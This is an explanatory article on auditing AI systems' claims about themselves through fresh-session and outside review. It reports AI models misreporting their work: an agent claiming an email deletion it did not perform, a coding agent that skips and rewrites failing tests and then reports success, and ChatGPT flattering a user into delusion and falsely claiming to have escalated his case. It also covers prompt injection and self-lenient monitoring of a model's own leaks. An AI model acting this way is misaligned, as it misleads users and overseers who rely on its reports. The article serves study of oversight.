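# Vanilla audits of AI systems: outside review that the audited system cannot write

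## What a vanilla audit is and how it differs from self-assessment

A vanilla audit is a check of an artificial intelligence (AI) system's claims about itself by a reader that the system did not shape. The reader is typically a plain language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that starts without the system's memory, instructions or past conversation, but it can also be a human investigator. AI systems now make many statements about their own work, and people act on them. This is most obvious with agents, which are language models connected to tools for sending email, editing files or running programs. When an agent reports that a job is finished, its owner moves on to something else.

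Agents sometimes report that a job is finished when it isn't. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty researchers tried to break a small group of agents that had their own email accounts and file storage. One researcher gave an agent named Ash a made-up password to keep secret. When Ash revealed that a secret existed, she asked it to delete the email about the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it offered to reset the whole email account, checked that she meant it, and then announced "Email account RESET completed". It had wiped only the mail setup on its own machine. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, where Ash's owner saw it. The next day Ash wrote "Nuclear options work" in a post about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

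A check of Ash's own machine would have supported the claim, because the mail was gone from there. The owner learned it was false by looking somewhere Ash's command had not touched. Shapira and colleagues saw several agents report a task as complete when the state of the system showed it was not. They were looking for examples of failure and did not estimate how often it happens.

### Self-claims and who judges them

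Ash's announcement is a self-claim, a statement an AI system makes about its own work, actions, workings, aims or states. Examples are "the email is gone", "that command was safe to run", "I remember you from last week", "I have no hidden goal" and "I enjoy these conversations". A self-claim can be true or false, and the term doesn't imply that the system is sincere or believes what it says. Self-claims differ in how much evidence there is to check them against. Opening the mailbox shows whether the email is gone, but nobody has a record that would show whether the system enjoys its conversations.

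A self-assessment is the audited system's own judgement of a self-claim, in any format. Examples include an answer to "are you sure?", a confidence score out of ten and a completed safety checklist. A self-assessment may well be correct, but it adds little independent evidence, because whatever produced a false claim may still affect how the system judges that claim. One such influence is self-attribution bias, which *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) defines as a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents it as the model's own.

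The audited system is the model or agent together with its memory, instructions and tools. Ash, for example, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that loads a set of text files into the model's context on every turn. These files hold the agent's persona, operating instructions and long-term memory, and the agent can rewrite all of them. A new chat with Ash would load the same files, so it would not provide an outside reader.

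A fresh session is a new conversation with a model that has none of the history, memory or persona behind the work under review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, defines a strict version in which the reviewing model receives only the finished work and a standard review prompt, without the conversation that produced the work or the instructions behind it. Song adapts the old rule that a different person should check the work, replacing the person with a different session. A vanilla audit doesn't need to withhold the instructions if a human wrote them, because sharing them gives the audited system no influence. Without them, a reviewer can tell whether a document is consistent but not whether it meets the request.

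In programmers' slang, "vanilla" means ordinary, after the default flavour of ice cream in the United States, according to the Jargon File, a glossary of hacker usage. Machine-learning engineers likewise call a standard neural network vanilla, and use "vanilla model" for one that nobody has modified since its release. A vanilla model still carries everything its developer trained into it, so it isn't neutral, and an audited agent that runs on the same model shares all of that training.

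"Vanilla audit" has no standard definition, and most of the evidence on the practice appears under other names. A workable definition is a review of an AI system's claims about itself in which the system did not write the reviewer's context, instructions, evidence or verdict. "Context" means everything a model reads before it answers. The definition also covers human investigators, which stretches the slang a little.

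### Why outside verification became a concern

The demand for outside checking is older than agents like Ash, and at first it concerned companies. By 2020 more than eighty AI organisations had published ethics principles. These were not binding, outsiders had little means of telling whether a developer followed them, and critics had begun to speak of "ethics washing". *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed shifting attention from principles to verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess with evidence and arguments. It drew a comparison with air passengers, who trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions that surround it rather than its publicity about safety.

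Brundage and colleagues put third-party auditing first among their ten recommendations, as an alternative to self-assessment. Developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, such as trade secrets, personal data and the risk of misuse, but the same reasons can help them avoid scrutiny. An independent auditor can examine the private material under agreed terms and report whether the developer's claims are true. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems, that somebody would have to pay for the work, and that some important claims cannot be verified at all.

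In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. The audits they describe, of leading AI developers, combine the two. They sort these audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor takes more of the company's information on trust, and at the highest the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible.

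A vanilla audit is closer to verification, except that the AI system makes the claim instead of a company. Some checks are easier than they would be with a company, because a user can get a second reading of an agent's bug report by opening a new browser tab. The change also creates a difficulty, because an agent with access to files may have written or edited the records an auditor would consult.

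### Fresh readers and adversarial readers

People often confuse fresh readers with adversarial ones. A fresh reader lacks the audited system's history. An adversarial reader is instructed to look for evidence that the claim is false, and its review is called an adversarial audit. Human auditors tend to have both qualities, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues credit outside auditors with fresh perspectives and healthy skepticism in a single sentence. With a language model, the context determines whether the reader is fresh, and the wording of the request separately determines whether it is adversarial.

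Song's reviewer is fresh without being adversarial. It is prompted to check facts, consistency, fitness for purpose, possible misreadings and gaps, none of which presumes that the work is bad. An adversarial reviewer that isn't fresh is just as easy to set up. A user can stay in the old conversation and type "give me the three strongest reasons why your answer is wrong", and the model will argue against its own work with its whole history still in view. Organisations do something similar when they use their own staff as a red team, a group that adopts an attacker's mindset to find flaws in a plan or system.

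In *Five Key Lessons for Auditing AI*, Brennen describes the adversarial attitude from the auditors' point of view. The IQT Labs teams that audited three AI tools between June 2021 and January 2023 began each audit by assuming that the tool was full of risks and vulnerabilities, which gave them a motive to look where others might not. Brennen recommends this attitude to internal as well as external auditors, so an auditor does not have to be an outsider to adopt it.

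A fresh reader may report a deliberate compromise as a mistake because it does not know the reasons for it. An adversarial reader, which is told to find faults, may invent some. A vanilla audit requires a fresh reader. Telling a reader to look harder is no substitute, because the old conversation stays in its context. The fresh reader can also be made adversarial, since freshness alone does not make it look harder, but this is optional.

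### Six routes of influence

Even a fresh reader may depend on the audited system in less visible ways. A route of influence is any point at which the system's output or training can shape the audit. There are six to look for:

1. The criteria: a coding agent writes the tests that will later decide whether its code works.
2. The selection of material: a researcher asked Jarvis, another agent in the study by Shapira and colleagues, to list all emails from a 12-hour window and got six, then asked it to cross-check and got 18.
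3. The records: Ash could edit its own memory files, so anyone who later consulted them would be reading what Ash had left there.
4. The auditor's context: an agent leaves the comment "already reviewed, safe to merge" in a file, and the auditor reads it along with the code.
5. The auditor's model: the agent and the auditor run on models from one family, meaning models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry, and both overlook the same error.
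6. The reply before the verdict: the auditor shows the agent a draft finding, receives a fluent explanation and softens the finding.

None of these requires intent to deceive. The fifth does not even require the agent to do anything, since the influence comes from training before the task began. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two reviewers err together because they share a component.

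An audit can leave the audited system some ways to influence it without being defective. For example, the system's reply can correct an auditor who has misread a file. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues address the same problem in audits of companies. They want developers to have a structured chance to correct factual errors without gaining undue influence over the conclusions. They are stricter about criteria, holding that auditors should be able to set their own measures instead of validating those the company chose.

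### One claim, three reviews

An invented example shows how the routes work. A developer asks a coding agent to repair a function that reads dates from invoices. The project has 40 automated tests, short programs that run the code and compare its result with the right answer. After the repair, two tests fail. The agent sets one to "skip" and calls it unreliable in a comment. In the other, it changes the expected answer to match what the code now returns. It then reports that all tests pass.

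The developer might ask the model "are you sure?" in the same conversation. The model then rereads its edits, its reasons for them and its earlier verdict, and gives another verdict. It may well mention the skipped test. But if it answers "yes, all passing", the developer knows hardly more than before, because the answer comes from the same model working from the same conversation.

Alternatively, the developer pastes the agent's closing summary into a fresh session and asks whether the work looks complete. No earlier verdict influences this review. It can catch a summary that contradicts itself or never mentions invoices, but it can't catch the skipped test, because the agent left that out. The review falls short of a vanilla audit because the audited system wrote all of the evidence.

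In the third version, the fresh session receives the developer's original request, the whole project and permission to run the tests. It runs them and gets 39 passed and 1 skipped. One test never ran, so the claim is wrong, and the auditor found this without relying on the agent's logs. An audit's load-bearing record is the log, transcript or file without which its conclusion would be unsupported, and here the auditor produced that record itself. The auditor still misses the altered test, because that test passes. To catch it, the auditor needs the tests as they were before the agent began. Running those gives 38 passed and 2 failed.

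| Route of influence | Asking the agent again | Fresh session, summary only | Fresh session that runs the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Open | Open | Open until the developer restores the original tests |
| Selection of material | Open | Open | Closed, since the auditor has the whole project |
| Records | Open | Open | Closed for the test result |
| Auditor's context | Open | Open, since the agent wrote the summary | Partly open, through the agent's comments in the code |
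| Auditor's model | Open | Open if the models share a family | Open if the models share a family |
| Reply before the verdict | Open, since the reply is the verdict | Closed | Closed |

Restoring the old tests is easy, but the shared model is a harder problem. Suppose 3 April appears on the invoices as 03/04, and the agent's model read it as March 4. An auditor from the same model family may make the same mistake and conclude that the two failing tests are wrong. A model from another developer might read the date correctly, and a person who knows the supplier's date format would. Because a review can be independent in some respects but not others, *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit's independence by who controls the auditor, which components the two systems share, and who could have altered the evidence. Professional codes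 treat independence as a yes-or-no question.

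## A chat user's discovery, read by a model that was not in the conversation

A person who doubts a chatbot can ask another one. By late May 2025, weeks of conversation with ChatGPT had convinced Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the outskirts of Toronto, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics. He described the discovery to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which put the chance that it was real near zero, and he stopped believing in it. New York Times reporters analysed the transcript for an August 2025 report, which DT Next reprinted as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*. This is about as simple as a vanilla audit gets, but *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) adds that Brooks had tried Gemini once before and that attempt had failed.

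### Three weeks in May

The conversation began on 6 May with a question about pi, after Brooks watched a video about it with his eight-year-old son. When he remarked that mathematics seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called the remark "incredibly insightful". Thirty-six messages after the opening question, it told him that he had "pierced the veil". Over the following days, it and Brooks developed a theory called chronoarithmics, in which numbers change over time. Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence.

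The user had not finished high school and could not follow the programs that ChatGPT wrote to test the theory. ChatGPT reported that it had cracked industry-standard encryption, which protects payments and messages, and urged him to warn the authorities. He wrote to the US National Security Agency and to computer security professionals. Almost nobody replied, which ChatGPT attributed to the seriousness of his findings.

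The reporters counted 300 hours of conversation over 21 days. (Milton calls it a 19-day exchange, which fits an end date of 24 May.) Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times. On 13 May he asked whether the theory existed only inside the conversation, and ChatGPT replied that he was "deep in the woods of something real". Each time, ChatGPT was assessing its own conversation, so the repeated answers added little to the first.

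Brooks also sent screenshots to four old friends, who were enthusiastic. They were outside the conversation, but they saw only what he had picked out of it, and they weren't mathematicians. His older brother, who came to visit, correctly told him to snap out of it. Brooks passed this outside opinion on to ChatGPT, the system being audited, and let it explain the opinion away in a long reply with a section on why he was not experiencing delusions of grandeur.

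### Two questions to Gemini

In Milton's account, Brooks first ran his theories past Gemini while he was worrying that security agencies were watching him. Gemini answered that if chronoarithmics were viable, he would be a modern-day Einstein, with "a mind operating on a level almost unprecedented in human history". Brooks needed to know whether the theory was viable, and the answer left that open, but to a man in his state it was one more compliment.

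On 24 May Brooks opened a new chat with Gemini. He had realised that his earlier prompts were leading, so he asked Gemini to suppose he had created a mathematical framework that let ChatGPT solve complex knapsack problems with historic efficiency, and to give the odds that it was incorrect. Knapsack problems are puzzles about packing the most value into a limited space. Gemini replied that the chances of such a discovery were "extremely low (approaching 0%)" and that the AI had more likely mirrored its user's excitement. Brooks asked about the tests ChatGPT claimed to have run, and Gemini dismissed those too. For the next half hour he passed each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT gave up the theory.

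The Times reporters concluded that Gemini recognised the delusion because it got the whole scenario in the first message, with no earlier conversation. They had some evidence for this from a test in which they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation, each under 20 messages long, and asked for the next reply. Wherever in the conversation the excerpt came from, both models answered much as ChatGPT had. When Brooks wrote that he was obsessed and hadn't eaten that day, both confirmed his breakthroughs and encouraged him to eat.

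Freshness can't be the whole explanation, though, if Gemini had also flattered Brooks earlier. On 24 May he asked for the odds of error, and that wording probably mattered too. We can't tell how much from one case, because he changed both the wording and the content of his question.

Brooks gave Gemini a description of what he and ChatGPT had built, so its verdict was mostly a judgement that claims of that kind are very rarely true. A reader that answered "almost certainly false" to every amateur who claimed to have broken modern encryption would hardly ever be wrong, but it would also reject the rare real discovery. Gemini could only infer that the work was almost certainly flawed, while Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, identified a specific fault when he reviewed the work itself at the reporters' request. He found that the formulas blurred precise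 technical terms with informal meanings of the same words. The programs didn't persuade him either.

### A report that nobody received

Steven Adler, who had worked for four years at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, read the full transcript and published an analysis in October 2025. *Chatbot Psychosis* (2025) reprints long passages from it. After the theory had collapsed, ChatGPT made another false claim about itself. When Brooks demanded that OpenAI hear about what had happened, ChatGPT replied that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks asked whether that was true, and ChatGPT answered that his distress had set off an automatic alert and that it had raised another one manually. A few hours later he asked for the status of the report, and ChatGPT told him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

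ChatGPT could not trigger a human review. Adler knew this from his time at OpenAI, but the messages were so insistent that he wondered whether the company had since added the ability. He asked, and OpenAI confirmed that it had not, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. So even an expert reader with the entire transcript could not determine from it whether ChatGPT had this ability.

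By then ChatGPT had apologised to Brooks and given him documents with names like "gaslighting log". The apology was another claim ChatGPT made about itself, though a user could easily take it as a turn to honesty. It agreed with what Brooks now believed, much as the earlier assurances had agreed with what he hoped. Tao looked at the mathematics, and that is the reason to accept that it was worthless.

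Brooks also wrote to OpenAI's support team himself. One reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him. Eventually a support agent acknowledged "a critical failure in the safeguards we aim to implement in our systems". A spokesperson told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that OpenAI had since improved its responses to people in distress. Brooks sued the company in November 2025. Among other things, he is asking for an independent monitor to audit OpenAI regularly.

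### How a long conversation builds up unsupported claims

The process starts with sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and praise them too much. It comes partly from training, in which people rate a model's replies and tend to rate flattering ones higher. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations with language models for their potential to disempower users, for example by validating a grandiose identity. It found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users gave higher approval ratings to exchanges with greater disempowerment potential, which is consistent with the training explanation.

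Adler used OpenAI's own classifiers, which are automated tools that label messages, to measure how much ChatGPT agreed with Brooks. Milton reports that in one conversation of more than 200 messages, they labeled 86% of ChatGPT's messages as agreeing unwaveringly with Brooks and 91% as flattering him as unique. These tools were outside readers of a sort, but even accurate readings help a user only if someone acts on them, and Adler told Nolan that the tools' signal was disconnected from the rest of OpenAI's safety process.

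Agreement then builds on itself, because a language model produces each reply by predicting what should follow the text so far, including its own earlier replies. Brooks wrote about 90,000 words and ChatGPT wrote more than a million, so most of the text ChatGPT was continuing was its own. Once that text described a revolutionary theory, the most likely continuation was more of the same story. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed the transcript for the Times, compares chatbots to improvising actors, who build on whatever has already happened in the scene. Stanford HAI's *AI's Delusional Spirals and What to Do About Them* describes a similar pattern in other users' chats. A person offers an unusual idea, the model affirms it and sometimes helps elaborate it, and the exchange escalates without the resistance that a friend or therapist would offer.

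Brooks did look for evidence, but ChatGPT supplied that too. It first wrote real programs to attack cryptographic puzzles, made little headway, and then reported success anyway. The supposed success against encryption led to the security threat, the threat led to the letters, and the silence that followed was taken as a sign of surveillance. None of these claims rested on anything that had happened outside the chat.

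Memory can carry all this into a new chat. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on a user's past conversations, in February according to the report in DT Next and in April according to Milton. The feature was on by default. As Toner told the Times, "when you start a fresh chat, it's actually not fresh". A user who opens a new chat for a second opinion may therefore be asking a model that still has access to the first opinion.

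A model that was not in the conversation has no earlier praise to stay consistent with and no record of what the user hopes to hear. It also sees only the final claim. Brooks came to believe that he had broken the world's encryption through many small steps, each only a little stranger than the last. Anyone told in a single sentence that a man without a high-school diploma did this in three weeks will want to know how.

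### A check that users can run themselves

In September 2025 the LessWrong user eggsyntax turned this into a procedure. LessWrong is a discussion site where many people who work on AI safety write, and its moderators had been rejecting a stream of supposed breakthroughs that chatbots had helped to produce. The post, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, recommends a quick test with a second model before anything more laborious. The steps are these, with the reason for each:

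1. Use a leading model that has never discussed the idea, preferably from a new account, and otherwise with memory, personalisation and custom instructions switched off. This keeps the old conversation out of the new one.
2. Decide how much weight the answer will carry before reading it. People find it easy to dismiss an answer they didn't want.
3. Attach a document that sets out the idea and the evidence for it. The new model then sees the whole claim at once and doesn't have to absorb it piece by piece.
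4. Don't mention whose work it is. The suggested prompt asks the model to finish with an email to "the author", which makes the user a third party. If the user claims the work, eggsyntax warns, models will often offer validation in place of critique.
5. Ask for a critical analysis that could come out either way. The prompt asks whether the project is valid and novel and whether the mathematics is correct. It mentions that people do interesting research with language models and that others have been fooled, and it tells the model to keep several hypotheses open and give each a probability.
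6. Don't take a critical answer back to the original chatbot. If that chatbot has fooled the user once, it will probably do so again by explaining why the criticism is wrong.

Brooks broke the last rule, but this did no harm because Gemini held its position through half an hour of rebuttals. His experience with his brother's warning shows the more typical danger.

The advice to hide authorship is plausible, but eggsyntax offers no measurements for it. The closest evidence comes from a Stanford study published in *Science* in March 2026. The researchers put interpersonal conflicts to 11 models, and the models sided with the user in around half of the cases where people did not, as Mountain View Voice's *That's a great point* (2026) reports. One question came from somebody who had left trash hanging on a branch in a park without bins. According to Fortune (2026), ChatGPT blamed the park and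 called the person "commendable" for looking for a bin. People on the Reddit forum where such questions appear replied that visitors should take their trash home. None of these users had spent weeks with the model beforehand, so a fresh session doesn't remove sycophancy by itself. But the study concerned people's conduct, and scientific work may be different. To measure the effect of authorship, researchers would have to submit the same document once as the user's own work and once as someone else's, then compare the verdicts.

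Anonymity may also help because models tend to judge work more leniently when the conversation presents it as their own, a self-attribution bias that Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues described. Chronoarithmics was the joint work of Brooks and ChatGPT, so ChatGPT could have judged it leniently for both reasons.

### Where the check can fail

The new model can go wrong in the same way as the old one. Eggsyntax warns that in a long discussion it may start to mislead the user once the user's wishes become clear, so the first answer is the most valuable. Some models also start out less reliable. In a comment under the post, eggsyntax planned to drop Gemini from the list of recommended models because it slipped into flattery even with the prompt. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* reports that when researchers at the City University of New York and King's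 College London later simulated a user with delusions, Gemini and xAI's Grok encouraged the delusions, while Claude and a newer version of ChatGPT did not. Gemini helped Brooks, but that isn't a reason to prefer it, and a user who has time should ask more than one model.

Results can also depend on how people reach a model. The Times reporters used the interfaces that companies provide for software developers. Researchers almost never test the apps and websites that ordinary people use, so *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares them with the developer interfaces in 56 conversations of 20 turns each.

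A harder limitation is that the user chooses what to paste, and the original chatbot has usually written much of it. A fresh reader can spot work that makes no sense on its face, such as Eggsyntax's example of a theory that adds the number of seconds since the Big Bang to a "level of meaningness". But it can't tell from a tidy document whether the chatbot invented the test results. A model would face a similar problem if it received an archive of chats in which a persona running on Claude claims to be one continuous individual. The model could check whether the persona's statements contradict each other, but not whether they are true, because every page of the archive would be the persona's own account.

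For this reason eggsyntax considers the next stage of the procedure more important than the second model's opinion. In that stage, the user states a testable hypothesis, registers its predictions in advance, and runs an experiment that could prove it wrong. The scientist Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that plenty of good science has no hypothesis or no experiment. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that anyone a chatbot had fooled would claim to be an exception. ChatGPT's encryption claim would have been simple to test in principle. Somebody else could have encrypted a message, kept the key and seen whether Brooks could read it. One expert did send him puzzles to crack, and then stopped responding.

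The reviewing model may also reject sound work. A model asked for critical analysis will usually find something to criticise, whether or not the work is sound, and eggsyntax reports no rate of false alarms. One commenter was building a theory with a chatbot's help when the post appeared, and felt "crushed and humiliated" to recognise the project in the post's list of warning signs. The commenter kept working, with a constant sense of dread, and still thinks the post risks discouraging people whose ideas are sensible. Another reader suggested engaging with the model's specific objections instead of deciding in advance how much weight to give its verdict. Eggsyntax replied that people in this position have usually had plenty of feedback on details but lack a judgement of the whole.

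Both suggestions are easier to follow if the user knows how harsh the second model is. The user can gauge this roughly by submitting a sound piece of work from the same field with the same prompt, preferably one too recent or obscure for the model to recognise. If the model attacks that work as well, its criticism of the user's own theory is much less informative.

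## Reviewing the same work in the old conversation and in a new one

When Allan Brooks took his theory to Gemini, he changed the model, the conversation and the wording of his question, and any of these could have produced the different answer. A controlled test keeps the work the same and changes only the setting in which a model reviews it. Khullar and colleagues ran such a test with ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

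### One action in three places

The models rated the correctness or risk of actions out of ten, in three formats. In the same-turn format, a model wrote a code patch (a set of changes to a program) and rated it in the same reply. In the previous-turn format, the patch appeared as the model's earlier message, and the user then asked for a rating. In the baseline format, the patch appeared in the user's message at the start of a new conversation, along with the bug report it addressed. The patch and the rating scale were the same in all three formats.

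The researchers could check some of the ratings because they took the bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch works. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, to get enough broken patches to study.

They used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones. AUROC is the probability that the reviewer rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format, and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where it rated a patch in the reply that produced it. These figures are for one model on one task, not an average over all ten.

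GPT-5 inflated its ratings of its own broken patches more than those of its working ones, so the ratings of the two groups overlapped more and the AUROC fell. Raising the threshold doesn't remove that overlap. AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so it would have stayed the same if GPT-5 had added a point to every patch of its own. A developer could then have corrected for the bias by requiring a higher score.

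The researchers also tested security, using prompt injection. They planted comments in the program files, disguised as instructions from the project's maintainers to write insecure code. They kept only the cases in which the model had obeyed, so every patch contained a vulnerability, and then asked the model whether to approve each patch. In one setting, self-attribution made the model five times as likely to approve it.

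In a simulated office, an AI assistant under threat of replacement read company email and could forward confidential documents to outsiders. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated such a disclosure 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the disclosure was its own earlier action. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

Telling a model that it had written the patch had little effect on its rating. In new conversations, the researchers attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, and a given model's average rating typically changed by less than half a point out of ten. The leniency appeared when the structure of the conversation implied that the model had written the patch. These results are only partly relevant to the practice of hiding who wrote something, because none of the labels attributed the patch to the user, and a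 model might still be more lenient toward work that the user claims.

### Why tests on stored examples miss the bias

Developers often test a monitor, a model that checks an agent's actions, on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. Khullar and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 this way, giving it GPT-5's patches but presenting them as Claude's own output. The model's AUROC stayed at 0.99.

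A developer who relied on a test like that would expect near-perfect separation, set the approval threshold to match, and then deploy the monitor on its own work, where it separates good from bad less well. The two AUROC figures come from different models, so they could reflect a difference between GPT-5 and Claude. But the researchers also had many pairs of models rate each other's code, and the inflation was concentrated where a model rated its own code. This counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that a follow-up question sounds less demanding than a fresh request, because that would have made the models lenient with every model's patches.

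The pattern has exceptions. In 200 computer-use scenarios that none of the tested models had generated, such as phishing emails and fake technical support, several models still underrated the risk of actions presented as their own. Results were less consistent for essays about ethical dilemmas, where seven of the ten models were, on average, harsher on an essay presented as their own. The study also used short interactions, so it's unclear how the bias behaves in the long sessions in which coding agents work.

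The cause is uncertain as well. When Khullar and colleagues presented the work on LessWrong, one reader asked how much of the effect came from having the rated material in the context twice, and how much from the process that led up to it. Starting a new conversation removes both, so it is the remedy in either case. Developers have a reason to resist it, because a follow-up question in the old conversation can reuse computation the model has already done on the earlier text and so costs less.

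### The self-correction blind spot

Researchers already knew that language models tend to favour their own writing. As Khullar and colleagues recount, work from 2024 found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for that text. Another study traced the preference to familiarity, since models give higher scores to text that is predictable to them, as their own text is. This tendency, called self-preference, involves a choice between different texts, so a strong model may prefer its own answer because that answer is better. Self-attribution bias is harder to justify because the text is identical in both cases.

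Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, applied the same idea to errors. In one version of a test, the model's own reply already contains a mistake, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model continues from there. In the other version, the user's message contains the identical mistake. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

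1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) / (accuracy when the error is the user's)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still arrives at the right answer. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average over 14 open models was 64.5%.

That figure describes planted errors, and it doesn't mean that models miss two thirds of their own mistakes because of who made them. Tsui also collected real errors that models had made and not corrected, and showed them to the models as the user's errors. The models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. They may be unable to recognise the rest wherever they appear, in which case a new conversation would not help.

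Tsui traced the blind spot to training data. Common training sets consist almost entirely of polished replies, and the typical reply has no words such as "wait" or "however" that mark a change of mind. Adding "Wait" after the model's error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced it by 76%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a small blind spot or even a negative one. But Khullar and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce Claude Sonnet 4's leniency towards its own code. The two results are compatible because a model can be good at correcting an answer while still writing it, which Tsui measured, and still be lenient when scoring a finished action, which Khullar and colleagues tested.

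### Cross-Context Review and its correction

A reviewer that already knows a piece of work may miss its errors as well as go easy on it. Song tested for missed errors with Cross-Context Review, in which a new session receives only the finished work and a standard prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each then received five planted errors, 150 in all. For example, one program for counting business days treated Saturday as a working day, and one presentation script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created.

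The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, with three runs of each. In the old session it reviewed the work either once or twice. In a new session it received either the work alone or the work with the original request.

Song scored the reviews with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of reported problems that match a planted error, and recall is the share of planted errors that the review found. F1 is calculated as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either of them is low. For example, a review that reports eight problems, including two of the five planted errors, has a precision of 25%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of about 31%.

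| Review condition | F1 in run 1 | F1 in run 2 | F1 in run 3 | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Old session, single review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 27.1% |
| New session, work and request | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Old session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper tested only run 1 for statistical significance and claimed that the ranking held in all three runs. Version 2 withdraws that claim because the new session came first only in run 1. On average, the new session with the work alone still did better than a second review in the old session (p = 0.004, where p is the chance of a gap at least this large if the conditions did not really differ). Its lead over a single review in the old session could easily be chance (p = 0.26).

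One run accounted for much of the difference. Song had run the reviews through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the supervising session had transcribed the findings into result files without keeping the reviewers' raw output. While reusing these files later, Song found that in the third run of the single self-review, 92% of the problem descriptions appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Such a script would normally read the findings from somewhere else. The supervising session may have pasted in genuine findings, edited them, or written them itself, and the records don't show which.

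Song excluded the run, whose low score would have reduced the self-review average from 27.1% to 24.5%. With the run included, the new session's lead over single self-review would have counted as significant (p = 0.043). The published advantage therefore depended on a record that an AI system had written and nobody could verify. The other runs have no raw output either, and Song describes them as unverified rather than clean.

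Even in the remaining comparison, more than the context differed. The reviews in the old session were in Korean and those in the new session were in English, while the scoring program compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors. This could have lowered the English reviews' scores, but the model may also reason better in English, so the net effect is unclear. The prompts, which appear in a follow-up paper, Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), also differed. The prompt for the second review asked the model to concentrate on parts it had not mentioned before. A reviewer that follows this instruction moves away from the errors it has already found and is likely to report weaker points instead. Some of the second review's poor precision (21.0%, against 26.2% for a single review) may therefore come from the prompt rather than the old conversation.

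The low F1 scores understate the reviewers' performance by an unknown amount, because the scoring program counted any real flaw they reported as a false alarm if nobody had planted it. The scores are still useful for comparing conditions.

### A self-reviewer that rejected too much

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured how reviews affected the final answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, attempted 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. Each reviewer then accepted or rejected the same 100 solutions. After a rejection, Gemini received the criticism and revised its answer once.

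In the self-review condition, the same Gemini model reviewed the solution. It received the problem and up to the last 2,000 characters of the solution, without the rest of the conversation, so the review was much closer to a fresh session than to a follow-up question. Tanveer compared this reviewer with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI.

| Outcome | Same model | Model from another family |
|---|---|---|
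| Wrong answers rejected | 41 of 48 (85%) | 27 of 48 (56%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 18 of 52 (35%) | 1 of 52 (2%) |
| Wrong answers repaired | 9 | 12 |
| Correct answers ruined | 3 | 0 |
| Rejections per repair | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% |

The same-model reviewer detected far more errors, but most of its rejections achieved nothing. Its F1, calculated from these counts, is about 77%, against 71% for gpt-oss-20b, so it would be the better reviewer by Song's measure. It is probably less useful to a person who has to act on the verdicts, because 18 of its 59 rejections were of correct answers, while the answers gpt-oss-20b rejected were nearly always wrong.

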